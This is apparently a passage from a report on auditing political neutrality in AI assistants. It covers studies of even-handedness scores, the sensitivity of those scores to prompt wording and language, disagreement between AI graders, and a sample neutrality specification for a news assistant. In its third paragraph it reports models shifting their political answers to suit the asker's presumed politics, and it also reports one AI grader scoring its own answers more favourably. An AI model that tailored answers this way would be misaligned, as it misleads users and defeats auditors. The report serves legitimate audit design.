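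The choice of topics can change an even-handedness score by several points. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI grader judged 85.5% of the paired answers even-handed, but only 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change. Leaving out those three topics would have raised the overall score to about 90% without any change in the models. In uneven pairs, the models helped the side in favor 11.5 times as often as the side against. An assistant with this tendency might favor a congestion charge when a resident asks about adopting one and oppose it when asked about abolishing one, so an auditor should ask both questions.

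The models also wrote neutral passages. Amayuelas and colleagues used software to place each one between the same model's arguments for and against. On public transport, the topic closest to a congestion charge, all 11 models' neutral passages shifted in the same direction between Portuguese and Chinese. But 88% of the total variation was among prompts that shared a model, language and topic and differed in wording, genre and focus, so one prompt is weak evidence about a model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise found that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's score on a political test.

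The person asking can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from opinion surveys. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models usually guessed that an unidentified asker was a researcher or pollster. The models were asked for their own views, so the effect on news summaries may be smaller. Still, an audit of answers about the congestion charge should include askers who say they drive to work and askers who say they take the bus.

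AI graders can disagree about whether the same answers are even-handed. In a check of 2,419 pairs of answers from *Clash of Languages*, Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini judged 97.2% even-handed. GPT often passed a pair if both answers contained substantial text, even if one of them rebutted the argument the user had asked for. Amayuelas and colleagues reviewed 12 of these disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. A third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did. All three agreed on which topics were worst.

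Rankings of models also seem to vary less between graders than scores do. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested answers about international conflicts, and two AI graders found different levels of bias but ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. Very small differences remain hard to interpret. In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller gap than the 11 points that separated Gemini and GPT as graders.

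Adding graders doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among AI graders helped little for this reason. Even a strong grader changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A coarse scale can also hide changes, as in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, where the grader's whole-number scores barely registered Llama's shift.

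### What to specify and how to test it

The table compares the main conceptions of neutrality, along with faithfulness, which is what the European broadcasters' editorializing score mostly measured.

| Conception | What to specify | How to test it | What the test can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural neutrality | The excluded factors and the rule for every item | Change only an excluded factor and run the system again | Slant in the rule itself, or proxies that the auditor didn't vary |
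| Equal viewpoints | Which questions are contested, which positions count and how to measure space | Ask mirrored questions, and measure each side's share in answers to open ones | Whether the evidence deserves an equal split, or whether a position is missing |
| Proportion of sources | The pool of sources and a way to label their positions | Change the mix of articles and check that the shares follow | Slant in the pool |
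| Proportion of reliable sources | How to rate outlets, the cutoff and when to ignore a tiny minority | Check outlets' claims with their names removed, and recompute the shares under several lists | Errors that all the reliable sources share |
| Proportion of residents | The population, the survey question and its date | Compare the shares with a new survey | Whether a popular belief is true |
| Cross-group approval | The groups, the candidate answers and the survey question | Ask each group to rate answers without knowing who wrote them | Errors that both sides share, and divisions within the groups |
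| Outcome neutrality | The groups and the result to equalize | Compare that result across the groups | Whether a gap comes from the system or from real differences between the groups |
| Faithfulness | The source, and whether tone counts | Compare each sentence with the source | Slant in the source |

Every test also needs a passing score and a baseline. The US Department of Energy's contract clause doesn't set a passing score, and the counts of outlets on Apple News couldn't provide a baseline.

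### A sample specification for a news assistant

The specification below follows the evidence on factual questions and gives equal space to the main positions on questions of value. It doesn't divide space by the number of articles, because that would reward whichever side publishes most. For example, a 400-word answer about the congestion charge might spend 100 words on what researchers know about traffic and 150 on each side's arguments. Its wording rule borrows from Anthropic, which wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and to avoid loaded terms.

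1. The assistant separates factual questions from questions about what to do. It answers factual questions from the best available research and says what remains uncertain.
2. On questions about what to do, it covers every position that at least 15% of residents or 20% of reliable articles support. Being undecided doesn't count as a position. Each position's share of the space for arguments must be within five percentage points of an equal share.
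3. An outlet counts as reliable if fewer than 5% of a random sample of its factual claims are wrong. Its politics don't affect the rating. The operator publishes the ratings and hears appeals.
4. The assistant ignores whether a publisher advertises with the operator, licenses content to it or belongs to it. It also ignores any guess about the user's politics.
5. It describes each position in terms that its supporters would accept. It attributes opinions, reports a source's hostility without adopting it, and prefers plain names, such as "charging zone" instead of New York's official "Congestion Relief Zone".
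6. If a political group runs a source, the answer says so in the text.
7. Every six months, an outside auditor tests at least 300 questions in several wordings and languages, with askers of different politics. Two AI models from different developers grade the answers, and a politically mixed panel checks a sample.
8. The operator publishes the results for each topic. If more than 5% of the answers on any topic break rule 2, it must fix the problem or explain publicly why it hasn't.
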